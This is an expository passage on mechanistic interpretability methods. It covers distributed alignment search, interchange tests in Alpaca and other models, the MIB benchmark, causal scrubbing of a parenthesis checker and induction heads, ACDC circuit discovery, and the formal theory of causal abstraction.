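Geiger and colleagues first tested a three-layer network that had learned the matching task described earlier, in which the answer is True if both pairs of objects match or neither does. Its inputs were random vectors. The role graph had one role for "the first pair is equal" and another for "the second pair is equal". With 16 neurons per layer and 8 directions for each role, DAS reached an IIA of 100% at the first layer, compared with about 50% by chance. A systematic search over assignments of roles to groups of neurons reached at most 60%, and converting the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of single neurons gave 73%.

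The 100% is the best of three runs with different random seeds, measured on the training pairs. It therefore shows that some rotation makes those swaps work, but not how well that rotation works on new ones. Two comparisons make the result more convincing. When the role graph instead assigned the identity of the first object to a site, the same procedure reached at most 55% at any layer. A second search, for that identity within the directions that held "the first pair is equal", reached 51%, so those directions seem to hold the relation itself and not a copy of one of the objects.

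The second experiment gave the same perfect score as the first, but closer analysis showed a different result. The network was BERT, trained further to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a car. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. The role graph had one role for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second. At layer 9, with 256 directions per role, DAS reached 100%, again on training pairs.

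Geiger and colleagues then looked for the identity of the first word inside the directions that seemed to hold the entailment relation. This time the search succeeded, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. What had looked like a stored relation between "taxi" and "car" was close to a record of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. This is the problem of the lost sum again. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the original test could not tell the two accounts apart. (The scores for systematic search in BERT repeat those for the equality network digit for digit, which looks like a copying error. The comparison with single neurons in BERT is better left to the converted rotations, which scored 47% to 51%.)

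### Price tags in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues extended the method from small, specially trained networks to Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. They gave it a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and an amount, and told it to answer "yes" if the amount fell within the range and "no" otherwise. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly. The study compared four role graphs. All four solve the task perfectly, so the model's answers alone could not have distinguished them.

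| What the model computes on the way to its answer | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The range as a single item | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The best scores are maxima over seven layers, many token positions and three random seeds, so they are somewhat inflated. But all four hypotheses were tested with the same search, and two scored much higher than the others. The successful sites also formed a pattern, with the boundary checks appearing around layer 10, shortly after the model had processed the amount, and again at the last token, just before the answer. Scores dropped sharply at the few tokens in between.

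In a yes-or-no task, the directions might hold the finished answer instead of the role, and some of the swaps can detect this. For example, if the range is 1.30 to 8.55, a base amount of 9.50 gives No and a source amount of 3.50 gives Yes. Both amounts are above the lower bound, so if the directions carry whether the amount is above that bound, swapping them should leave the base's answer at No. If they held the finished answer, the swap would change it to Yes.

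Wu and colleagues also tested the learned directions in conditions that were absent from training. A rotation trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars, so the directions seem to encode the result of a comparison and not a particular price. Adding an irrelevant passage before the instruction lowered the best score for the two-boundary graph from 0.86 to 0.83. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" lowered it by the same amount. With that change, the directions stopped working mainly in the last few layers at the final token, where one would expect the model to turn the comparison into an answer.

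These transfer tests are stronger evidence than the headline scores. When Wu and colleagues ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task, it found directions with an IIA of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always predicting the most frequent answer. The search could even find directions that pushed the random model towards the words "dog" and "give". But the random model's scores fell to 0% on every transfer test. A high IIA in a large model can therefore come partly from the power of the search, a problem discussed later under controls.

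In the runs where Boundless DAS found a role, the learned window for each role covered only 5% to 10% of the directions in the residual stream. In the other runs, the window shrank to nothing.

### How rotations compare with other features

A rotation trained for one role graph should beat features found without that graph, and *MIB* measures by how much. For each role in its causal variable track, the benchmark compares DAS with four alternatives. The simplest copies the whole activation. The other three choose what to copy from a fixed list of neurons, principal components (the directions of greatest variation) or sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. All three list-based methods use the role graph to train a mask that selects items from the list, but the list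 itself is made without the graph. For most tasks, the score is IIA, averaged over layers and also reported at the best layer.

One of the tasks, RAVEL, tests whether a method can separate facts about the same city. The roles are the city's country, continent and main language. If the base prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and the source is a sentence about Tokyo, swapping the continent should change the answer from Europe to Asia, while swapping the country should leave it at Europe. *MIB* balances the base prompts so that half are about the swapped fact and half are about a different one. A site with no effect should therefore score around 50%, and so should a swap that transfers everything about the city.

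In another task, the model answers a multiple-choice question such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered options. The hypothesis in the role graph is that the model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. To separate position from letter, the base and source prompts use different letters and put the right option in different positions. If the source's answer is fourth, swapping the position should produce the fourth letter in the base prompt, while swapping the letter should produce the source's letter.

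The scores at the best layer of Llama-3.1 were as follows (in %):

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Position of the answer | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 | 91 | 65 |
| Mask over neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 | 73 | 58 |
| Mask over principal components | 74 | 54 | 57 | 74 | 56 |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 | 65 | 55 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 | 68 | 45 |

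DAS has the best score in every column. Sparse autoencoders do worse than the mask over plain neurons throughout, and for the language of a city and the position of an answer they do no better than copying everything. The pattern is much the same in Gemma-2 on the city facts and the position, with DAS at 85% for the continent and 93% for the position. The comparison is fair for a researcher who already has a role graph and wants to find where its roles are. It is less informative about autoencoders as a source of hypotheses, because DAS cannot generate hypotheses.

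For the position role, the average over layers shows the difference between DAS and copying the whole activation better than the best layer does. In Qwen-2.5, copying the whole activation scores 99% at the best layer and DAS scores 100%, apparently because the activation at some layer holds little else that matters to the answer. Averaged over all layers, copying the whole activation scores 49% and DAS scores 78%. The rotation in DAS can pick out the position at layers where the activation also holds the letter.

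For the indirect object task, the benchmark instead uses the squared difference between the logit that the role graph predicts and the logit the model produces, so lower is better. With swaps at the attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small, DAS scored 2.08 for the identity of the repeated name and 2.20 for its position. Copying the heads' whole output scored 2.82 and 2.45. The gain is modest, and for position the mask over neurons did almost as well as DAS, at 2.22.

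Rotations do worst on the carry. Half of *MIB*'s addition pairs were random, and the role graph predicts no change for about half of those. It always predicts a change for the other half of the pairs. A site with no effect would therefore score about 25%, so DAS, at 65% in Llama-3.1, clearly has some effect. But some of that may come from information other than the carry. One of the benchmark's example pairs has 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source. Removing the carry from the base turns 92 into 82, which is also the source's total, so a swap that copied everything would pass too. In Gemma-2, DAS reached 35%, the same score as copying the whole activation. *MIB* suggests that the two models' scores differ because Llama-3.1 reads a multi-digit number as a single token and Gemma-2 doesn't.

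### Three explanations of a pronoun

Later work has used DAS to test which of several rival roles a model relies on. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about two people. In one example, the first sentence uses "they" for a technician, the second uses "she" for a customer, and the third has a blank where the technician's pronoun belongs. A model that tracks the technician's pronoun would correctly choose "they", one that repeats the most recent pronoun would choose "she", and one that relies on stereotypes about technicians would choose "he". The researchers treated each strategy as a role graph and trained Boundless DAS on all three in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

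The search found every mechanism in every model, with IIA at the best layer ranging from 0.60 to 1.00. No mechanism scored highest in every model. But the mechanisms often predicted the same pronoun in this first search, so directions that carried one mechanism could also score well for another. Trinley and colleagues therefore built three sets of 14,400 examples. In each set, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source and the third predicts a different one. The scores changed a good deal. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the correct binding of pronoun to person scored 1.00 in the first search but 0.52 on the set meant to isolate it.

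In the more informative test, Trinley and colleagues froze each rotation and applied it to the sets built for the others. In Gemma-2, the recency rotation scored 0.99 on the set that isolates recency, and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two. The binding and stereotype rotations behaved much more like each other. On the same three sets, the binding rotation scored 0.26, 0.51 and 0.44, and the stereotype rotation scored 0.14, 0.70 and 0.70. Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency has its own subspace, while binding and stereotype overlap. This is a weaker result than the three separate mechanisms that the successful searches alone had suggested.

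The study also reports that a weighted mixture of the three mechanisms accounts for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. It measured this by copying whole activations at the chosen layers, with no learned rotation, so the result does not show that the subspaces DAS found account for that much of the behaviour.

### A carry that would not swap

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) returns to the carry, this time in a model that writes out its working. It studies the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3-Instruct at two points in training, after the model had learned from worked examples and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

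Dalton chose pairs in which the swap should change only one digit. For example, in 1342 + 2423 = 3765, a carry into the tens column would change the answer to 3775. Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 such pairs at layers 7, 15, 23 and 31, at two points in the written working, just after the previous column and just before the column whose digit should change. Dalton then used another 256 pairs to choose among the runs and 64 held-out pairs to compute the final score.

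| | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted answer, tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Predicted answer, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The held-out scores amount to one of 64 pairs and eight of 64 pairs. The swap usually left the target digit unchanged, and in the earlier version of the model it often damaged other digits. The search had not narrowed to a small part of the residual stream. Both learned windows covered just over half of it, compared with 5% to 10% in Alpaca.

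Two other interventions also failed. Moving the activation along a probe's carry direction had no more effect than moving it along random directions. Copying the whole residual stream for the eight tokens before the target column never produced the complete predicted answer. Yet probes could decode the incoming carry at the end of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

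### How to read a failed search

Dalton's result has at least four possible explanations, and Dalton does not claim to have settled on one.

**The site may be wrong.** In the equality network, the two relations scored 100% at the first layer, 57% at the second and 50% at the third. A search of only the third layer would have found no trace of roles that the network used in the first. Dalton tried four of 32 layers, always one place at a time. Olmo also writes out its working. In separate experiments, Dalton blocked the model's attention to parts of this text and found that statements about carries influenced what came next, more so in the later version. If the model can look up a carry in its own text, overwriting one activation may not override that text, just as copied heads in Quirke's experiments had to compete with the instruction still in the prompt.

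**The map may be wrong.** A rotation followed by a swap of coordinates can only isolate a role that occupies a flat subspace. If small and large values of a role differ in the length of a vector and not in its direction, no choice of directions will separate the role from the other information in the vector. Non-linear maps improved results in the competition that followed *MIB*, which fits this explanation, although the evidence in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* comes from one team with two methods. However, a sufficiently flexible map can pass the test on almost any network, as a later section explains.

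**There may be too little data, or the training may have got stuck.** Scores on the training pairs would help distinguish the two. A rotation that works on its training pairs but fails on new ones has probably overfitted. If it fails on both, the researcher should check the site, the map or the optimization. Dalton's tuning scores are as poor as the held-out ones, so bad luck with the last 64 pairs can't explain the failure, but neither figure measures how well the rotation fitted the 1,024 training pairs. The number of pairs alone is also a poor guide to whether there is enough data. The shared task lists 34,400 training examples for addition, yet DAS did not find the carry in *MIB*. It lists only 110 for the multiple-choice questions, and DAS found the position of the answer with an IIA above 90%.

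**The network may have no such role.** People who add on paper carry the one, but a language model may reach the same totals by another method. Researchers usually want to draw this conclusion, but a failed search supports it only as far as the other three explanations are unlikely. Wu and colleagues point out that failing to find a structure with Boundless DAS does not prove its absence, because the search covers only some maps and only the role graphs that someone thought to test.

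A failed search is stronger evidence against a role when the same search succeeds for a different role. In Alpaca, the midpoint of the price range reached only 0.70, while the lower-bound check reached 0.90 with the same model, layers and kind of map. This makes a bad site or faulty training a less likely explanation for the midpoint's result, although the search could still have missed a midpoint stored in a non-linear form. The equality network shows a similar contrast between the two relations and the identity of the first object. Dalton's study has no successful search for comparison. It would be useful to run the same search, on the same 1,024 pairs, for something the model must have at that point in its working, such as which column it is about to add.

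## Resampling everything the hypothesis permits: causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests one role at a time and leaves the rest of the network running on the base input, so it reveals little about the parts outside the role graph. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests the whole graph in a single run. It replaces every activation that is exchangeable under the hypothesis and measures how much the network's performance changes, which should be very little if the hypothesis is right.

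### The hypothesis as three objects

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis should account for the mean of f(x) over a dataset D, where f(x) is a number assigned to each input x, usually the network's loss on x. Redwood Research writes a hypothesis as a triple (G, I, c), where G is the network's graph, I is the interpretation, and c maps the roles in I to nodes in G. Since G has to compute f, it includes the loss calculation as well as the network, so every input includes its correct label. I runs on the same inputs.

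Any node of G without a role counts as unimportant, and so does any arrow of G that has no counterpart in I. Redwood Research acknowledges that, for a node with a role, testing whether activations are interchangeable is weaker than testing whether the node represents that role.

Researchers may redraw G in any way that leaves f(x) the same for every x. This lets them test claims about part of an activation. Suppose they believe that a head's output a matters only through an estimate φ(x), which they can compute from the input. They rewrite the output as

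a = φ(x) + (a − φ(x))

and claim that the second term, the error of the estimate, is unimportant. Scrubbing then takes that error from a random input. If the estimate is poor, the error contains something the network needs, and performance drops. To test a claim about a direction, they split the activation into its component along the direction and the remainder.

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call the freedom to redraw the graph one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. For example, if a network has zero loss on every input, a graph consisting of the constant 0 also computes f. The definition allows this graph, although it explains nothing about the network.

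### From the output back to the input

Redwood Research's worked example is a network that takes three numbers. Nodes A, B and C each read all three, and node D combines their outputs into an answer. According to the interpretation, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, C has no role, and D computes whether at least one check succeeded.

In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3, so the hypothesis permits running the network on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation from (8, 0, 4). It also permits the same exchange at D, because at least one of the first two numbers is above 3 in each input. It doesn't permit the exchange at B alone, since 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. It permits C's activation to come from any input.

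The algorithm makes as many of these exchanges as it can at once, working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset.
2. Start at the output node and look at each node that feeds into it.
3. If the interpretation says that a feeding node matters here, draw a new input at random from all those that give its role the same value as the current reference does. Treat this input as the reference for that node, and repeat from step 2 with the nodes that feed into it.
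4. Give all the other feeding nodes their activations from a single random input, drawn without any condition.
5. On reaching the inputs, compute forward again with the values collected on the way, and record f.
6. Repeat for many reference inputs and take the average.

Here is one possible run with (5, 6, 7) as the reference. The draws for A, B and C are made up for illustration.

| Node | What the new input must match | Input drawn | Numbers the node reads |
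|---|---|---|---|
| D | One of the first two numbers is above 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) | None directly |
| A | The first number is above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 1, 9) | 4, and two random numbers |
| B | The second number is not above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 6) | 3, and two random numbers |
| C | Nothing | (1, 7, 2) | 1, 7 and 2 |

In the original input the second number was above 3, but B now receives a 3. The hypothesis permits this because D only had to match on the combined result, which the check on the first number keeps true. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should still favour "true" about as strongly as usual. If B also relied on the third number, or D on C, the random numbers would affect the answer.

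### The tree of copied inputs

In this run A, B and C each receive a different version of the input, which can't happen in an ordinary run. To picture this, we can unroll the network into a tree with a separate copy of the input for every path from input to output. Replacing an activation is then the same as changing all the input copies on the branch that leads to it.

Each copy, taken alone, is an ordinary input. If we draw an input at random and then draw another from those that share its role value, the second has the same distribution as the first. Scrubbing therefore changes only how the copies relate to each other. Chan and colleagues describe this in terms of entropy, a measure of randomness. Each role must receive the same combinations of incoming values, with the same frequencies, as in ordinary runs. Scrubbing uses the distribution over input copies that has the most entropy while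 meeting this condition.

The copies also add a lot of computation. The algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, as Redwood Research confirmed in reply to a reader. For example, an interpretation with ten layers of two roles, each feeding both roles in the next layer, has 20 roles but 1,024 paths.

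Step 4 uses one random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node. If each unimportant node had its own random input, the result would depend on whether the researcher drew an attention layer as one node or as one node per head.

### Why the replacements come from other inputs

Redwood Research argues that replacing activations with zeros or means tests the wrong claim. It adds that these replacements can take the network outside its normal range of activations, affect the score unpredictably, and hide variation that the network relies on.

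Fixing part of a network at its mean can distort the score. For example, a network that estimates prices might have a part that carries no relevant information, but fixing that part at its mean might raise every estimate. The ablation would then improve the score on items that the network usually undervalues and worsen it on items that it overvalues. We couldn't tell from either change whether the part carries information about the price.

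Zero ablation can also mislead when the network has learned to compensate for missing parts. In a network trained with dropout, for example, a backup might take over whenever a certain part outputs zero, so zero ablation would make that part look unused. Resampling gives the part a normal-looking but wrong value, so the backup stays inactive and the error shows up in the output.

### The percentage of loss recovered

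Scrubbing produces an average loss, which researchers usually convert to a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_network).

L_network is the loss of the original network, and L_baseline is the loss under a hypothesis that explains nothing. If these are 0.2 and 1.2, and the scrubbed network has a loss of 0.5, the hypothesis recovers (1.2 − 0.5)/(1.2 − 0.2), or 70%. The percentage is negative if scrubbing raises the loss above L_baseline, and it exceeds 100% if scrubbing lowers the loss below L_network.

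The percentage depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Chan and colleagues shuffle the labels, so that the network's answers no longer match the questions. This baseline has a higher loss than guessing without any information, because the loss penalizes confident wrong answers far more than uncertain guesses.

Averaging can also hide changes in behaviour. Suppose a network has losses of 0.2 and 0.8 on two inputs, and scrubbing swaps the two losses. The average stays at 0.5, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the loss on each input has changed. A commenter discussing *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* suggests averaging the absolute change in loss on each input instead, which gives 0.6 here, but adds that this may still miss two effects that cancel within the same input.

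Chan and colleagues considered comparing full distributions of results but decided against it, because the hypothesis would then have to explain any noise in the network's behaviour. They point out that even a randomly initialized network would need an explanation. That seems a fair reason not to demand a perfect match on every input, but researchers can still report the changes on individual inputs alongside the average.

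### A network that checks parentheses

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The network has three layers with two attention heads each. It achieves 99.99% accuracy and a loss of 0.0003 on the random strings in the test.

Earlier work had suggested how the network does this. A string is balanced if it passes two tests. It must contain equally many opening and closing parentheses, and as one reads it from right to left, the opening ones must never outnumber the closing ones. The team's hypothesis had three claims:

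1. Three heads pass all the important information to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the first number is the layer, counted from zero) report whether the counts are equal and whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 reports whether the string passes the right-to-left test.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the position of the first parenthesis. There, head 0.0 has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses in the string.
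3. Head 2.1 gets its information from all positions, each of which reports whether the part of the string from there to the end passes the test.

The team scored each version of the hypothesis on 2,000 scrubbed inputs:

| What the hypothesis claims | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1, with equal counts only | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Claim 1 in full | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
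| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Nothing (shuffled labels) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The first two rows differ only in how they treat strings like ")(()", which have equal counts but start with a closing parenthesis. Under the simpler version, when the reference was balanced, scrubbing could take the activations of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from such a string. Both heads also detect a wrong start, so these activations pushed the network towards "unbalanced". Adding the condition about the first parenthesis reduced the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The team notes that the 88% alone would not have revealed that anything was missing. The two versions agree on most strings, and a role that usually agrees with the true one scores nearly as well.

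The second claim has less support than its 88% score suggests. When the team replaced head 0.0's output on these paths with its output on a random string, the network still recovered 84%, so knowing what head 0.0 computes adds only about four percentage points. The other information the hypothesis preserves, such as the first parenthesis and the right-to-left test, is probably enough to separate most strings. The version in the table also claims that head 0.0 encodes the proportion along a single direction, and treats the rest of its output as unimportant error. Adding this claim did not lower the score.

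Claim 3 was harder to get right. Head 2.1 detects a failure anywhere in the string, and scrubbing gives it activations from up to 40 different strings, one for each position. If any of these activations contains a trace of imbalance that the hypothesis omits, the head may detect a failure. The first version of the claim recovered only 77%, with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings. The team then noticed that head 0.0 attends somewhat to earlier parentheses as well as later ones. Adjusting the claimed proportion to account for this raised the score to 84%.

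Adding detail to a hypothesis permits more exchanges and so normally lowers its score. All three claims together involve up to 51 different inputs in one run. But the unadjusted version's score rose from 77% to 84% when the team split head 2.1's input at each position into several terms and claimed that only some of them mattered. Drawing the terms from different strings had weakened the traces of imbalance. The team concluded that the gain was not legitimate, because the more detailed hypothesis also permits drawing all the terms from the same string, which returns the score to 77%.

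The full hypothesis's 72% is also lower than the score for a constant guess. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a network that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, which is 87% of the loss recovered on the same scale. The team acknowledged this after publication, but argued that the scrubbed network keeps the original's high confidence, so every wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. The accuracy partly supports this, because the scrubbed network gets 82% of strings right, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The hypothesis does capture something real about the network, but less than "72% recovered" suggests.

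### Induction heads in a small language model

The second study examined induction heads, which continue repeated text. When "Dursley" appears in a passage and "Durs" appears later, an induction head helps predict "ley". In the usual account, a previous-token head in the first layer records at "ley" that "urs" came just before it. When "urs" appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the position with that record and copies "ley".

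The team tested this account in a language model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, using web text that ended in tokens after which repetition is often informative. The model's loss was 0.160. Running the two induction heads on an unrelated passage raised it to 0.213, so the hypothesis had to explain a gap of 0.053. Because this baseline removes only two heads, the percentages aren't comparable with those for the parenthesis checker.

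An induction head has three inputs, the query, keys and values, which researchers can scrub separately. The head attends to earlier positions whose keys match its query, and copies content from the values at those positions. In the usual account, the query and values depend only on the tokens at their own positions, and the keys depend only on the previous-token head. The table shows the loss recovered (in %) when the team scrubbed each input to the induction heads according to this account, and when it scrubbed all three together.

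| Hypothesis | Query | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Add all first-layer heads, without their input-dependent attention | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Let the query and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Replace that step with a simple rule for three of the heads | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
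| Add a rule for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The usual account recovers 35%, a loss of about 0.194. It does worst on the query. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token and so change its representation in a predictable way, which the induction heads seem to take into account. The induction heads also match more than one token. In the example, both " D" and "urs" match the earlier text. Allowing for this raised the total from 62% to 76%.

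Leaving four heads intact brought the score to 91% but explained less about how they work. For a more informative hypothesis, the team used the fact that three of the four heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer, attending to a copy has nearly the same effect as attending to the token itself, because the head receives only the tokens. The team therefore estimated each head's output as if it always attended to the current token, and treated the error of that estimate as unimportant. This hypothesis recovered 86%, the figure Redwood Research gives in its summary. Adding a rule for cases where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or around quotation marks, raised the score to 89%.

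These percentages concern where the induction heads get their information. The interpretation in this study was the network's own graph with some arrows removed. In all but the last version, each remaining node stood for its own activation. The last version exchanged activations between inputs that shared a more abstract role value, namely whether the previous-token head should behave as usual at a given position. The study is therefore good evidence that information reaches the heads by more routes than the usual account allows, but weaker evidence about what the network computes along those routes.

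### What its authors made of the method

Redwood Research lists several kinds of hypotheses that scrubbing cannot test well, including claims about continuous quantities. Scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs with exactly equal role values, so it would not swap them between inputs with proportions of 0.50 and 0.49, even if the network processes both the same way. Redwood Research considers this inconsistent, because in practice it accepts hypotheses that preserve performance only approximately. It has tried a version in which the hypothesis gives a probability for each swap, but this raised new problems, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

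The dataset must also contain inputs that are interchangeable under the hypothesis. Suppose that, under a hypothesis, only a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at three other positions matter. Even a large collection of web text may contain just one such passage, leaving nothing to swap it with. If two roles always vary together in the dataset, scrubbing can't show which of them the network computes. A hypothesis can also pass while being false or incomplete in important ways, as the next section explains.

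Even without these problems, the score is hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one author wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The author proposed judging explanations by how useful they are for another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network, while still using scrubbing to search for good explanations.

Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, later called the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He considered the negative results the main contribution, and they helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. When the team scrubbed an explanation of the indirect object task, he found the results mediocre. He thinks few others adopted the method because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. A colleague replied that it had worked on several toy models, including one that does modular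 arithmetic, where the published explanation held up well.

### Reducing the test to edges

The induction study came close to testing which connections in a network matter for a task, which is a simpler question. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for these connections. Their algorithm, ACDC, needs prompts that elicit a behaviour and a corrupted version of each prompt that does not elicit it. For the indirect object task, a corrupted prompt might contain three unrelated names.

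ACDC starts with the network's full graph, G, and gradually removes edges to obtain a subgraph, H. A removed edge carries its activation from the corrupted prompt, while the others carry whatever the current run produces. To compare H with G, the algorithm uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The search goes from the output towards the input:

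1. Take a node and temporarily remove one of the edges that lead into it.
2. Run the reduced graph on all the prompts and compute its average KL divergence from the full network.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Continue with the node's other edges, then with the next node.

With τ = 0.01, for instance, an edge would be removed if its removal raised the divergence from 0.100 to 0.102, but kept if its removal raised it to 0.150. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

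In causal scrubbing terms, ACDC performs only step 4, the replacement of unimportant inputs. It has no counterpart to step 3, because its circuit has no role values for two inputs to share. The circuit shows which parts feed into which, but a researcher still has to work out what each part computes, which Conmy and colleagues leave to further work.

In return, ACDC avoids the tree of copied inputs. Every removed edge takes its activation from the same corrupted prompt, so the network computes each node only once per run. ACDC still takes a lot of compute because it tests edges one at a time, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 at the level of detail that Conmy and colleagues chose. The KL divergence also prevents the cancellation described earlier, because it can't be negative and a change on one prompt therefore never offsets a change on another.

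In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, which earlier researchers had all found by hand and which covered all five types of component in the published circuit. This comparison is only as reliable as the published circuit, and Conmy and colleagues describe this kind of metric as imperfect.

The algorithm was also sensitive to its settings. In one case the order in which it tried the edges changed the result, and the choice of corrupted prompts often mattered. Two of the test networks were tiny transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC performed poorly on both when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced them with zeros. Resampling is therefore not always the better choice for finding a circuit.

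## What can be proved about passing the tests

The theory of causal abstraction defines exactly what it means for a role graph to describe how a network reaches its answers. Researchers usually want to conclude this when the network gives the predicted answer on every swap in an interchange test, but the definition requires more than an IIA of 100%.

### Exact abstraction

Geiger and colleagues compare complete states, not only answers. The state of a network is the list of all its activations in one run, and the state of a role graph is the list of all its role values. Let τ be a function that translates network states into role-graph states, and ω a function that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the role graph. The role graph C is an exact abstraction of the network N if

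τ(N_i) = C_ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω can translate. Here N_i is the network's state after the intervention, and C_ω(i) is the role graph's state after the translated one. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the role graph. In the version that interpretability researchers use, τ must also read each role from its own group of parts, with no overlap.

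In the carry example, the intervention copies the site's activation from 18 + 11 into a run on 27 + 64. The translated state must then contain a ones sum of 11, a tens sum of 8, a carry of 0 and an answer of 81, but IIA checks only the answer.

A network can get a perfect score without being an exact match for the abstract model, because the test usually covers only a few of the possible swaps. Four digits give 10,000 addition problems and 100 million ordered pairs of problems, so a test on 200 pairs leaves almost all of them unchecked. Swapping one role at a time also leaves out combinations of swaps, which Geiger and colleagues did test for their hand-built equality network.

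A test that compares only answers also cannot check roles that never affect the answer. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) gives an extreme case in which the network and the role graph both always output the same constant. The role graph can then contain any computation before its output and still score 100%.

Even an exact abstraction may be incomplete, because τ can ignore parts of the network. For example, a role graph whose only intermediate role is the carry can be an exact abstraction of a network that also computes the tens sum. The graph has an arrow straight from the input digits to the answer and doesn't describe the steps in between.

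### One network under both tests

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing can disagree about the same hypothesis. Take an addition network with four parts:

| Part | What it computes | Does the last layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| U | Last digit of the ones sum | Yes |
| T | Tens sum | Yes |
| A | Carry | No |
| B | Carry | Yes |

The last layer outputs 10(T + B) + U. For 27 + 64, that is 10(8 + 1) + 1 = 91.

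Suppose a researcher thinks that the network adds ten only if A and B both indicate a carry. This hypothesis is false because the last layer ignores A, but it gives the right answer to every sum and passes causal scrubbing. Scrubbing replaces A's activation with one from another sum that has the same carry, and it chooses matching replacements for the other parts in the same way. The answer to 27 + 64 remains 91, and the hypothesis recovers all of the loss.

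An interchange intervention exposes the error. If we copy A from 18 + 11, the hypothesis predicts 81, because the copied value stands for no carry, but the network still outputs 91. With random digits, the prediction fails on about a quarter of pairs, those in which the base has a carry and the source doesn't. Scrubbing never creates such a case, because it only swaps activations with the same role value.

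If the researcher claims only that B holds the carry, interchange interventions on B give the predicted answer on every pair, because U and T keep running on the base input. Scrubbing treats U and T as unimportant and replaces their activations with those from a random sum. The network then answers correctly only when that sum has the same last digit and tens sum, which happens about 0.7% of the time. The hypothesis is right about B but is a poor account of how the network adds, because it leaves out U and T.

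Neither test is stricter overall. Jenner and colleagues compared both with other methods and found that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Causal scrubbing, for instance, accepts a role graph in which every node repeats the whole input. No two different inputs then share a role value, so scrubbing is not allowed to exchange anything and leaves any network's performance unchanged. An interchange test would reject this graph because the graph never produces an answer. Scrubbing is stricter in another respect, because its tree of copied inputs lets one part of the network send different values along different routes.

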